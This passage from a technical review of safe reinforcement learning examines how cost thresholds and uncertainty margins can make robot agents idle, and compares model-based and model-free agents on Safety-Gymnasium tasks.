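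Errors this small are hard to remove by training. A predicted 0.2% chance of cost adds only 0.002 to the cost decoder's loss if the step is safe, but 6.2 if it is unsafe. On an unsafe step, a prediction nearer to zero would add even more. Training therefore favours predictions slightly above zero wherever the model cannot rule out a hazard.

A higher limit lets plans with these errors pass, but it also lets dangerous plans pass. With a limit of 25, plans can pass with false predictions of up to 0.025 per step. But the filter adds up all the predicted cost, so it treats 15 false predictions of 0.02 the same as a single step with a 30% chance of a violation. Both plans have a predicted cost of 0.30, which passes at a limit of 25 and fails at a limit of 2.

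Strict cost limits can reduce reward even without a filter. Huang and colleagues tested several limits with BSRP-Lag, which follows a trained policy and does not search. On SafetyPointGoal1, lower limits brought the cost closer to zero over 8 million steps, but the reward tended to fall too. They also found that OSRP-Lag, which adds a penalty on long-term cost, was more conservative than OSRP on SafetyPointGoal2.

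### Fixed thresholds in practice

Latyshev and colleagues tested the choice of threshold directly. They kept SPOWL's world model but selected plans with the constrained cross-entropy method, using a threshold fixed throughout training. Each plan covered only three steps, and they compared two ways of estimating its cost.

| Estimate | What it counts | Thresholds tested |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Predicted cost over three steps, plus a critic's estimate of all later cost | 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 |
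| Local | Predicted cost over three steps only | 0.01, 0.1, 1 |

When the threshold was too low, the agent explored very little and its reward hardly improved. Higher thresholds allowed it to learn, but violations rose steeply.

With the global estimate, an agent can stall early in training because the critic estimates the cost of following the current policy after the plan ends, and that policy is still unsafe. If the policy incurs a cost of 1 on 5% of steps, for example, and the discount factor is 0.99, the critic's estimate will be about 5. A plan with three safe steps would then exceed a threshold of 1 or 3 because of the costs expected afterwards. Latyshev and colleagues found that reward began to rise only after the average cost estimate had fallen below the threshold. The stall can therefore be temporary, but with a strict enough threshold it may last for the whole of training.

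The agent learned faster with the local estimate. Latyshev and colleagues attribute this partly to optimistic cost predictions early in training, when the model had seen few unsafe examples. But planning only three steps ahead gives the agent little warning of a hazard. A threshold of 1 is also very lenient for such a short plan. They calculate that an agent could accumulate about 70 violations in a 200-step episode, or roughly one every three steps, without exceeding it. The agent needed a much smaller threshold to stay safe, and it then earned much less reward. A threshold of 0.01 allows only about 0.003 of predicted cost per step, close to the 0.002 in the SafeDreamer example, so small false predictions could have blocked many plans here too.

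These results suggest that a threshold suited to a trained agent may be too strict for one early in training. Latyshev and colleagues responded by making SPOWL's threshold change with the predicted cost of its own policy.

### Caution about unfamiliar places

Some agents add a safety margin to the predicted cost when the model is uncertain. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), for instance, uses the model's epistemic uncertainty to calculate a pessimistic estimate of future cost. A simple version of the idea is

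$$\tilde c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + \kappa\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted cost, *u* measures the uncertainty, for example by the disagreement within an ensemble, and κ sets how cautious the agent is.

This uncertainty margin can rule out safe floor. If it adds 0.01 per step in unfamiliar places, a 15-step plan through them has an extra cost of 0.15. SafeDreamer's rule would extrapolate that to 10 per episode, far above a limit of 2. A plan to stay put has almost no margin, because the robot remains in a state where the model's uncertainty is low. The margin therefore makes standing still look better than driving, which a false cost that is the same everywhere would not do.

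Pessimism doesn't have to make an agent stop moving. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* derives a guarantee of sublinear cumulative regret, which means that the agent's total shortfall from the best achievable result grows more slowly than the amount of experience. An agent that idled forever would fall short by the same amount in every episode, so the guarantee rules out permanent idling wherever a better safe policy exists. But the guarantee relies on a calibrated model, meaning one whose uncertainty estimates are wide enough to cover its errors, and this is hard to ensure with a neural network.

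Model-free agents can also be too pessimistic to make progress. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a grid maze with two paths to the goal. The short path earns more reward and usually costs less, but a guard occasionally appears there and causes a very high cost. An agent that considers only average cost takes the short path. A risk-averse agent, which gives more weight to the worst outcomes, should take the long one. But when the guard appeared rarely enough, the risk-averse agent took neither path. According to the paper, the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too cautiously to find out that it was safe.

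How an agent combines several cost estimates also affects its caution. SPOWL has an ensemble of cost critics, and Latyshev and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the value that these critics learn to predict. Taking the average gave the best balance. The minimum led to underestimated cost and dangerous violations, while the maximum led to overestimated cost and worse solutions.

A small bias in this calculation can grow large, because each critic learns partly from the ensemble's estimate for the next state. Suppose five critics are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their maximum will be too high by about 0.06. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeated updates could raise the predicted future cost to nearly 6, even in a completely safe place. Real errors are not independent, so the actual bias may be smaller.

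Latyshev and colleagues also compared taking the maximum and the average across critics in the penalty that trains SPOWL's policy. The maximum made the agent safer overall, but on SafetyPointGoal2 and SafetyPointPush1 it reduced reward without a matching gain in safety. They chose the average of five critics for the final agent.

### An agent that stops moving stops learning

Overestimates of danger tend to last longer than underestimates, so the errors that remain late in training are more likely to make an agent too cautious. An agent that mistakes a hazard for safe floor drives into it and collects data that can correct the estimate. If it mistakes safe floor for a hazard, it stays away and never collects the data that would reveal the error. This applies to a model-free agent's critics as much as to a learned model.

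Idling also fills the agent's records with useless data. An agent might record 100,000 varied steps and then stand still for another 900,000. If it draws 64 recorded sequences for each update, as SafeDreamer does, only about six of them will show the robot moving. The model therefore trains mostly on standing still and learns little about how to get round a hazard.

Some parts of training discourage an agent from staying still. An idle agent is below its cost limit, so its Lagrange multiplier falls, though only slowly when the limit is near zero. SafeDreamer's training also rewards the policy for varying its actions, but these variations may largely cancel out and not take the robot far. The underlying conflict, as Latyshev and colleagues describe it, is that an agent has to encounter potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate model, but would already need to know where the danger is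 to avoid them all.

### How to tell idling from other failures

When an agent has zero cost and almost no reward, it may have learned to stay put, or the robot may be unable to walk or may be making slow progress. Return, cost and cost rate are often not enough to tell these cases apart.

In Latyshev and colleagues' tests on SafetyDoggoGoal1, CPO, CVPO and PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 all finished with zero reward and zero cost. These results do not support the paper's statement that model-free algorithms learned the task successfully. The agents may have been idling, or they may never have learned to control Doggo's four legs. When SPOWL relied on planning alone, it had a low cost rate early in training because it could not yet make Doggo move in a chosen direction.

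The model-free agents' cost rates, averaged over the whole of training, were between 0.022 and 0.033 per step. Their robots must therefore have moved into hazards before their cost fell to zero. However, a robot with legs can stumble into a hazard without being able to walk, so the cost rates don't show whether these robots ever learned to walk.

SafeDreamer's near-zero reward on SafetyAntGoal1 comes from a technical problem. It needs episodes longer than 16 steps to collect data, and episodes in this task can end sooner. According to Latyshev and colleagues, it therefore could not start learning. On their own, SafeDreamer's reward of 0.2 and cost of zero could be mistaken for excessive caution.

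Simpler robots make it easier to rule out some causes. Yang and colleagues tested several model-free methods on Push tasks with a cost limit of zero. With Ant, four of the methods had no successes and no cost, which could mean that the robot idled or that it couldn't walk. With Mass, a robot that can move directly to any nearby position, TRPO-Lagrangian had no cost but succeeded in only 5% of episodes, so an inability to walk can't explain those failures. The robot wasn't always standing still either, because its average return in a separate test was -0.39, and a robot that never moved would have a return of zero. With Point, PPO-Lagrangian's return was -5.6, so that robot must have moved a good deal in the wrong direction.

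Yang and colleagues also gave PPO-Lagrangian a separate controller that could already drive to a chosen point. The agent only had to choose the points, but its reward on SafetyPointPush1 was still only 0.16, compared with 5.69 for their own method. This suggests that poor steering was not the main obstacle. In a test with a real robot arm, TRPO-Lagrangian again had zero cost and failed all ten attempts. But the arm was not idling, since it moved towards the box before failing to push it to the goal.

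Papers seldom report direct measurements of movement, which would make these cases much easier to distinguish. The table shows the results one would expect from such measurements.

| Behaviour | Distance from start | Speed | Size of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Near zero | Near zero | Small, or cancelling out |
| Circling in a safe corner | Small | Moderate or high | Moderate or large |
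| Unable to walk | Small | Low | Often large |
| Slow progress | Often grows | Usually low | Small or large |

Video can distinguish between failures that produce similar metrics. For example, a Doggo struggling on its back may cover about as much distance as one shuffling around in a corner. Video also shows how an agent reached its average return. SafeDreamer had a return of 1.1 on SafetyDoggoGoal1. If the reward is 1 for each metre of progress, the robot may have moved about a metre closer to the goal in every episode without arriving, or it may have reached a goal in a few episodes and stood still in the rest.

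Another check is to train the same algorithm for the same number of steps without any safety cost. If the robot still cannot reach the goal, caution is not the main problem. TD-MPC2 earned 27.9 on SafetyDoggoGoal1, so 5 million steps are enough for at least one algorithm to learn to walk, though PPO and CPO may need more. One can also remove the hazards and run the trained agent again. If it then heads for the goal, it was already able to walk.

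Stopping may also be the right action. Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where it learned to pause when traffic ahead was dense and to drive on when the road cleared. It reached its destination in all ten test runs. Over a few seconds, its speed and position would have looked just like those of an idling agent, so telling the two apart requires measurements over the whole episode.

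## Do model-based methods do better than model-free ones?

Some model-based methods do much better than model-free ones, but others are so cautious that a model-free agent would get more done. In 2025, Latyshev and colleagues tested both kinds by training several agents on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Every agent had the same kind of observations (motion sensors and distance readings) and 5 million steps of experience.

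Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average reward per episode, then the average cost. SPOWL and SafeDreamer are model-based and are designed for almost no cost. The other methods are model-free, with their cost limits in brackets.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian (2) | PPO-Lagrangian (25) | CPO (25) | CVPO (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 19.2 / 31.0 | 15.3 / 22.9 |
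| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 3.2 / 26.1 | 2.0 / 22.6 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 1.5 / 33.5 | 4.4 / 24.2 | 2.4 / 25.5 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 1.3 / 22.8 | 10.1 / 53.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 21.6 / 25.6 | 20.2 / 34.8 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
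| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 | 0 / 0 | 4.3 / 41.5 |

SPOWL earned the most reward on six tasks. On the other, PointButton1, it came within 0.1 of CVPO at a tenth of the cost. SafeDreamer had zero or almost zero cost on five tasks, but on three of those its reward was 1.1 or less. (On AntGoal1 this was because it could not collect data from short episodes.)

The model-free agents often had a substantial cost and earned little reward. On PointGoal2, all four earned between 1.8 and 3.2 at a cost of 22.6 to 35.9, while SafeDreamer earned 5.2 at no cost. The three agents with a cost limit of 25 met it in 10 of 21 cases. Three of the misses were by less than 1, well within the variation between runs. But the agent earned a reward above 10 in only two of the ten successful cases, both on PointGoal1. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 met it only with Doggo and Ant, where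 it earned almost no reward.

The zeros on DoggoGoal1 are inconsistent with Latyshev and colleagues' statement that model-free algorithms learned that task. Latyshev and colleagues also call PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2 the worst agent for both reward and safety. Its rewards were very low, but it had a lower final cost than the version with a limit of 25 on four of the seven tasks.

Some of the averages may not be close to the result of any single run. SafeDreamer's average cost on PointPush1 was 7.3, with a spread of 10.4. If the spread is a standard deviation, those figures could come from three runs with costs of 0, 0 and 22, in which case SafeDreamer was unsafe in only one of them.

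### Cost during training

An agent with a low cost at the end of training can have committed many violations earlier in training. The next table converts some of Latyshev and colleagues' cost rates into average cost per 1,000 training steps, the length of a standard episode.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian (2) | PPO-Lagrangian (25) | CPO (25) | CVPO (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
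| PointGoal1 | 13.3 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 36.1 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| PointPush1 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 25.3 |
| PointButton1 | 26.9 | 15.9 | 39.5 | 39.2 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 33.2 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 20.8 | 17.4 | 26.0 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 35.9 |

SPOWL's lead is much smaller when cost is counted over the whole of training. On PointGoal1, its final cost was one-thirteenth of PPO-Lagrangian's with a limit of 25, but its total cost over training was more than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's (about 66,500 steps in violation, compared with about 180,500). On four of the seven tasks, SPOWL's cost over training averaged more than the customary limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, although it easily met that limit at the end.

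SafeDreamer had the lowest average cost, no doubt partly because it accomplished so little. On PointPush1, however, it had the lowest training cost of any agent and earned more reward than any model-free agent. Cost rates are misleadingly low for an agent that never learns to move properly. With Doggo, for example, CPO incurred less cost than SPOWL during training but ended with no reward, while SPOWL ended with 19.0.

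### Earlier results for model-based agents

Huang and colleagues reported much better results for SafeDreamer in 2023. They trained it from camera images on five tasks, ran each experiment five times, and compared the agents after 2 million steps. The BSRP-Lag variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer earned as much reward as the unconstrained DreamerV3 at nearly zero cost. Safe SLAC's cost leveled off well above that.

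SafeDreamer also gave up little reward on two visual driving tasks. In Car-Racing, where each step on which a wheel skids adds to the cost, it scored 763 with a cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3 scored 775 with a cost of 580. On FormulaOne, a racetrack with barriers, SafeDreamer earned about a fifth less reward than DreamerV3 but cut the cost from 56 to 0.4. Huang and colleagues tested no other safe agent on either task, so these results show how little reward an agent can lose by driving safely, but not how safe methods rank against each other.

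LAMBDA learned quickly. Working from images, it reached rewards similar to SafeDreamer's within the same 2 million steps. Ray and colleagues gave their model-free Point and Car agents 10 million steps and direct sensor readings. However, Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's cost limit from 25 to 2 for the comparison with SafeDreamer, and LAMBDA's cost was far above the new limit.

Huang and colleagues tested only two tasks with vector inputs, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. The model-free agents reduced their cost on these tasks but earned little reward. MBPPO-Lag, which trains a PPO-Lagrangian policy in a learned model, stopped improving its reward once its cost was fairly low. The settings may explain this. Jayant and Bhatnagar, who designed MBPPO-Lag, tuned it for a cost limit of 18, which they scaled to 0.36 for short simulated episodes. Huang and colleagues kept the same scaling but set a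 very strict limit of 2, which gives 0.04, so the agent could allow a violation in at most one simulated episode in 25.

In *PIGDreamer*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the image comparison with 4 million steps and three runs. LAMBDA again earned high rewards but broke the limit, and never learned a usable policy for PointButton1. Safe SLAC failed on PointPush1 and on a task with a more realistic car, and had many violations. SafeDreamer was safer than either. The team's own agent, PIGDreamer, which used extra information such as the exact positions of the hazards during training, earned more reward than SafeDreamer on most tasks. The replication is not fully independent, because Chunhe Xia co-wrote both papers.

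*Nightmare Dreamer*, by Oseni, Wang and colleagues, makes the strongest claim about sample efficiency. Its agent works from images and switches to a more cautious policy when its model predicts too much cost. It trained for 1 million steps, and the model-free agents for 10 million, on two Circle tasks, in which a Point or Car robot moves in a circle and incurs a cost for every step outside a boundary. Nightmare Dreamer reached a high reward sooner and kept its cost near zero.

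Oseni and colleagues describe this as nearly a 20-fold gain in efficiency, meaning that their agent overtook the others after as little as a twentieth of the steps. The gain may be smaller on other tasks, because a fixed boundary is easier to learn than a layout of hazards that changes every episode. The experiment also included no other model-based agent, so it is unclear whether any good world model would have done as well as Nightmare Dreamer.

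### Why SafeDreamer's results differ so much

On PointGoal1, SafeDreamer matched an unconstrained agent's reward with a cost near zero in its designers' tests. In Latyshev and colleagues' tests, it earned less than half of SPOWL's reward and had a cost of 10.3.

The change from images to sensor readings cannot be the whole explanation, because SafeDreamer also did well in Huang and colleagues' two vector tasks. But they had altered the inputs for those tasks to make them easier for a model to learn, and had given the image-based agents both a front and a rear view, partly to help agents that plan. Latyshev and colleagues used the ordinary sensor and distance readings. If these are harder for a world model to predict, it will make more errors about cost, and SafeDreamer's cost filter is very sensitive to such errors.

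The cost limit can make this worse. Huang and colleagues could set the limit to zero for vector inputs, but only because the agent did not use its cost decoder there. Anyone who moves SafeDreamer to a new kind of input therefore has to reconsider both the limit and how the agent estimates cost.

SafeDreamer may also need different settings for each task. Huang and colleagues recommend tuning four parameters that control the Lagrange multiplier when using it on other safety tasks. Huang, Wang and colleagues list a cap of 0.75 on the multiplier for a group of agents that includes SafeDreamer, compared with 0.1 originally. On PointGoal1, the penalties for reckless driving cancel out its reward at a multiplier of 0.53, so a careless agent could stop moving under the higher cap.

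SafeDreamer's reward also depends on the variant, and on PointButton1 the OSRP variant earned more than BSRP-Lag. Latyshev and colleagues list a single result for "SafeDreamer" without naming the variant, so its reward of 0.1 on that task may not be the best SafeDreamer can do.

Researchers also tend to know their own agent best and tune it most. When Huang and colleagues tested LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, they changed the cost limit and a few other settings but kept the rest, which the designers had chosen for a cost limit of 25. They put more work into the model-free agents, enlarging their networks from two layers of 64 units to four layers of 512. SafeDreamer may have been at a similar disadvantage in Latyshev and colleagues' tests. Their results are good evidence that SafeDreamer does not transfer easily to new inputs and robots, but weaker evidence of how well it would do with careful tuning.

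### Comparisons from 2026

Newer work has done little to settle the question. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) compares SafeDreamer with ITES, a model-based agent that steers towards a series of intermediate goals. With a cost limit of 40, ITES earned a reward of 19.6 on PointGoal1 at a cost of 32.8. PPO-Lagrangian earned 13.0 at a cost of 25.8, and SafeDreamer earned 12 at a cost of 10.3.

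SafeDreamer's figures for PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 are identical to those in the 2025 paper, including the spread between runs. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so the figures probably come from the same experiment rather than a second one that confirms it. They left SPOWL out of the new comparison, although its 2025 results on PointGoal1 were better than those of ITES on both reward and cost.

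The paper also reports a result for MBPPO-Lag on a harder version of PointGoal1, where the agent receives a reward only for reaching a goal, not for moving closer to it.

| Agent | Uses a learned model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | Yes | 8.6 | 33.5 |
| FOCOPS | No | 7.6 | 22.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 6.9 | 32.6 |
| MBPPO-Lag | Yes | 6.2 | 34.1 |
| CUP | No | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| SafeDreamer | Yes | 0.5 | 3.2 |
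| TD3-Lagrangian | No | 0.1 | 64.7 |

MBPPO-Lag did slightly worse than PPO-Lagrangian, the model-free method it builds on. This is surprising because, as Gorbov and colleagues note, MBPPO-Lag had access to the obstacles' true positions, while the other agents had to infer them from distance readings. Of the model-free methods, only CUP and TD3-Lagrangian failed to learn the task, although Gorbov and colleagues write that simple model-free algorithms cannot learn it. FOCOPS, which like CPO limits the cost and size of each policy update, came close to ITES with about a third less cost. At a cost limit as loose as 40, a learned model does not seem to guarantee any advantage.

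*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built for speed, tests PPO and several model-free safe methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, Sauté PPO and FOCOPS. Fast simulation suits these methods because they need so many environment steps. It also weakens one of the main reasons for using a model, which is to learn from fewer of those steps.

### What a fair comparison should hold constant

A fair comparison requires giving agents the same observations, because even small differences can affect the results. Younger gives his world model 53 of the 60 usual readings, leaving out the accelerometer and some motion readings that a robot on a flat floor hardly needs. He also trains each model only once and ends episodes at the first violation. His figures are therefore useful for comparing his own planners, but not for ranking them against SPOWL or PPO-Lagrangian.

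A fair comparison also requires the agents to have the same cost limit. Huang, Wang and colleagues compare PIGDreamer at a limit of 2 with published results for model-free agents at a limit of 25. On CarGoal1, CPO earned a reward of 23.2 at a cost of 28.2, and PIGDreamer earned 14.5 at a cost of 4.2. CPO might be better at the task, or it might have earned more because its higher limit let it drive through more hazards. Running both agents at both limits would help show which explanation is right.

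Any claim about sample efficiency must compare agents over the same number of real steps, which should be counted in simulator steps. SafeDreamer repeats each action it chooses for four simulator steps, so it makes a quarter as many decisions as an agent that chooses an action at every step. A plan with the same number of actions also covers four times as many simulator steps. Huang and colleagues recognised that this matters and changed the action repeat in LAMBDA and Safe SLAC from two to four.

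A fair test should also report computation. In Huang, Wang and colleagues' image tasks, SafeDreamer took 24 to 30 hours to run 2 million steps on a powerful graphics processor, and LAMBDA took 28 to 37. On Gorbov and colleagues' less powerful hardware, SafeDreamer took 34 hours on the Safety Gym tasks, while ITES took 12 hours for the same number of steps. A model-free agent in a fast simulator could use those hours to collect far more experience. With a real robot, the number of steps matters more than computation, because each step takes time and each collision may cause damage.

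Researchers need to count violations both during training and at the end, since the ranking of methods can change between the two. Final measurements also need enough episodes to catch rare accidents. Suppose an agent has a cost of 50 in 2% of episodes and zero in the rest. Its average cost is 1, but a test of ten episodes, the number Huang and colleagues used for each measurement, would contain no accidents 82% of the time. With 128 episodes, as in *CRAX*, that chance falls to about 8%.

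Repeated runs are just as important, because the same agent can learn quite different policies from different starting points. In one paper, Huang, Wang and colleagues give three results for PIGDreamer on CarGoal1, with rewards of 14.5, 17.3 and 17.4 and respective costs of 4.2, 0.4 and 0.9. These results differ by more than some of the gaps researchers use to rank methods.

### Steps, bodies and limits

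Model-based agents have the clearest advantage when real steps are scarce. SPOWL's results after 5 million steps are better than the model-free agents' on nearly every task, and more training might not close the gap. Huang, Wang and colleagues list results from SafePO, Ji and colleagues' collection of algorithms. SafePO's agents trained for 10 million steps in Oseni and colleagues' comparison. If they also did so for the results Huang, Wang and colleagues list, doubling the training made little difference to the model-free agent CPO on CarGoal1. It earned a reward of 23.2 at a cost of 28.2, compared with 21.6 at 25.6 after 5 million steps in Latyshev and colleagues' tests. SPOWL earned 31.3 at a cost of 1.0. CPO's reward did rise on PointButton1, from 1.3 to 6.8, though different code may account for some of that.

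This efficiency comes partly from prediction and partly from training repeatedly on old data, which model-free methods such as CVPO can also do. CVPO earned more than twice as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which discard their old data, on PointPush1 and PointButton1, though it had no clear advantage on PointGoal1 or CarGoal1. Comparing a model-based agent only with methods that discard their data will usually exaggerate the benefit of the model.

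Model-free methods are a reasonable choice when the robot is simple, there are few obstacles and the cost limit is 25. On PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CVPO earned rewards of 14.5 to 21.6 at costs of 20 to 35. Some would need a slightly lower cost target to stay within the limit, but they are fast and fairly simple to run. They did much worse on PointGoal2, which has the same robot as PointGoal1 but more obstacles, so a simple robot alone doesn't make a task easy for them.

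There is less evidence for complex bodies. SPOWL was the only safe agent in Latyshev and colleagues' tests to do well with Doggo or Ant. SafeDreamer's failure on AntGoal1 was technical, and Huang, Wang and colleagues found that it could control an ant robot from images. It earned a reward of 10.7 at a cost of 0.9 on one ant task, and 2.5 at a cost of 1.0 on another with eight hazards. With a humanoid robot, it earned only 0.3 at a cost of 10.8. PIGDreamer earned 14.2 on the ant task with eight hazards, which suggests that SafeDreamer's low reward there came from what it had learned about its surroundings rather than an inability to walk.

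Gorbov and colleagues tried to separate the contribution of the model from that of intermediate goals. They tested ITES, which uses both, on an ant robot in a C-shaped maze, where the robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it and the floor near the walls was unsafe. ITES succeeded in 88% of attempts. SafeDreamer and two model-free agents never succeeded, and they had few violations mainly because the robot stayed where it was. Another model-free agent, which used intermediate goals, succeeded about as often as ITES, so the intermediate goals seem to explain ITES's success in this maze. The learned models made ITES safer, reducing violations by 42% compared with that agent.

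In Latyshev and colleagues' tests, all the agents that combined a cost of 2 or less with a reward above 1 were model-based. Which of them is best depends on the cost limit. The usual rule puts safe agents first and then ranks them by reward. With a limit of 25, this rule would place SPOWL first on all seven tasks. With a limit of 2, SPOWL would fail on PointGoal2 and PointButton1, where its costs were 4.8 and 5.4. SafeDreamer would then rank first on both, with rewards of 5.2 and 0.1.

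## What reduces collisions without stopping the agent?

SPOWL, the agent that did best in Latyshev and colleagues' tests, adjusts its cost threshold to its policy's current performance. A fixed threshold tends to be too strict for an agent early in training, so it hardly explores, or too loose for one that already drives well. Other researchers have tried to avoid this problem by alternating between two policies, by using a penalty that tracks the agent's actual cost, or by using planners that calculate a safe path instead of sampling until they find one.

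### Plans that must beat the policy

SPOWL trains a policy with the augmented Lagrangian and also searches for a plan at every step. The plan covers only three steps, because longer plans take much more computation and depend more heavily on an uncertain model.

To set its thresholds, the agent runs the policy several times in the world model and records a short sequence of actions from each run. It estimates the total reward $J_R$ and total cost $J_C$ of each sequence, using critics for everything after the third step. With *n* sequences, the thresholds are the averages

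$$d_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_R^{(i)}, \qquad d_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_C^{(i)}.$$

The agent then samples more sequences from a normal distribution, as in the constrained cross-entropy method. A sequence passes if its predicted reward is at least $d_R$ and its predicted cost is at most $d_C$. The agent keeps the passing sequences with the highest reward as elites, samples again around them and repeats. If no sequence passes, SPOWL's search uses the policy's own sequences as the elites, whereas SafeDreamer's search ignores reward when too few plans are safe.

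Suppose a robot is driving towards a hazard, and three runs of its policy have predicted rewards of 4.2, 4.8 and 6.0 and predicted costs of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. The thresholds are then 5.0 for reward and 0.6 for cost. None of the three runs passes both tests, but the agent also samples four other sequences.

| Sequence | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight across the hazard | 6.9 | 1.4 | Fails on cost |
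| B: close past the edge | 5.8 | 0.5 | Passes |
| C: a wider route | 5.2 | 0.3 | Passes |
| D: braking hard | 4.6 | 0.1 | Fails on reward |

With a fixed cost threshold of 0.2, only D would pass, and the robot would brake. If the threshold were 2, all four would pass, and the search would favour A. SPOWL's thresholds exclude both A and D, so the next round of samples concentrates on routes past the hazard.

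When the search ends, the agent selects the first action of one of the elite sequences and compares it with the action the policy would choose. It carries out the planned action only if the critics' estimates of its future reward and cost are at least as high and no higher, respectively, than those for the policy's action. For example, suppose the policy's action has an estimated reward of 5.1 and an estimated cost of 0.5. If the planned action's estimates were 5.3 and 0.4, the agent would carry it out. If the planned action's estimated cost were 0.55 instead, the agent would follow the policy, even though it would expect less reward.

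This last comparison needs no simulated steps, so it can catch a plan that looked good only because the dynamics model was wrong. It is less useful against errors in the critics, because the critics' estimates also make up most of each plan's score. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward, the three simulated steps would account for only about 3% of that score.

Latyshev and colleagues report that the adaptive threshold balanced exploration and safety, whereas fixed thresholds sacrificed one or the other. But the adaptive threshold is relative to the policy's own expected cost. If that cost is 20 early in training, a plan with an expected cost of 19 can pass, which lets the agent keep learning but also keep colliding. They acknowledge that SPOWL may violate the constraint early in training, before good policies emerge. The only absolute limit applies when the policy is trained,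 where an estimated cost above 0.1 is penalised.

The relative standard could also keep an agent that has already stopped from moving again. An idle policy has a predicted cost near zero, so a plan to move would pass only if its predicted cost were just as low. SPOWL did not get stuck this way on the seven tasks tested, probably because its thresholds are loose while the policy is still learning to move.

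### How much planning contributes

Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with one version that always followed its plan and another that always followed its policy. Neither was better everywhere.

On PointGoal1, where the robot's movements are easy to predict, planning helped the agent earn reward. But it also raised the cost rate, because unsafe steps were much rarer than safe ones and the model took longer to learn about cost. On PointPush1, where the robot pushes a box, planning reduced the cost rate. Latyshev's team attribute this to the agent looking ahead, which lets it avoid pushing the box into a position that would later bring the robot into danger. On DoggoGoal1, the policy learned much faster, and planning caught up only near the end of training.

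On most tasks, SPOWL earned more reward by switching between its policy and planning than by using either alone, with an especially large advantage on PointPush1. Over 60% of its actions came from planning. These results suggest that a policy is most useful when the robot's body is hard to control, and that planning is most useful when an action's consequences are easy to predict but the policy hasn't learned them yet.

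SafeDreamer's results on PointPush1 seem to contradict this. The variant that followed a trained policy learned to wedge the robot into the box more readily than the variants that searched at every step. Huang and colleagues suggest that background planning, the trained-policy approach, may suit static environments that call for precise movements.

The two papers disagree partly because they measured different things. Huang's team compared rewards, whereas the evidence for planning alone in SPOWL was a lower cost rate. An agent that plans by searching could be poor at discovering how to push a box but good at avoiding hazards while pushing it.

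SafeDreamer and SPOWL also searched for plans differently. SafeDreamer plans 15 actions for the Point robot, or 30 numbers, and in the image version of PointPush1 it had to find all of them by random sampling. SPOWL plans three actions, or six numbers, and includes the policy's own sequences among the candidates in every round. Once the policy has learned to wedge the robot into the box, the search can start from that technique and improve on it. If this explanation is right, SafeDreamer should do better on PointPush1 when its search also receives sequences from the policy. Huang and colleagues supplied such sequences only on two Goal tasks, so they did not test this.

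Results also differ on whether a world model should learn to reconstruct what the agent observes. SPOWL's model predicts only its own compressed state, the reward, the cost and their long-term values. When Latyshev and colleagues added a decoder to reconstruct the observation, the reward fell substantially and safety did not improve. SafeDreamer could not reduce its cost on PointGoal1 without a decoder. The difference in inputs may explain this. Reconstruction helps an image model keep track of hazards, but SPOWL's inputs already include the distances to hazards around the agent, so a decoder adds little information and may compete with the model's other training objectives.

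### One policy for reward and one for safety

SPOWL's policy has to weigh reward against cost. Oseni and colleagues' agent, Nightmare Dreamer, uses a separate policy for each. The control policy learns to maximise reward and ignores cost. The safe policy takes over when the model predicts that the control policy will soon incur too much cost.

At each step, the agent simulates what would happen if it followed the control policy for the next *H* steps. It adds up the predicted costs, including the cost in the present state:

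$$C_{\text{sum}} = \hat c_t + \sum_{i=1}^{H} \hat c_{t+i}.$$

If the sum exceeds a safety budget, the safe policy chooses the next action. Otherwise, the control policy does. Suppose the budget is 1 and the predicted costs for the present state and the next four are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The sum is 2.2, so the safe policy acts now, although the robot is not yet in danger. On the next step, the agent repeats the calculation from the robot's new state. Each calculation needs one short simulation, compared with thousands in SafeDreamer's search.

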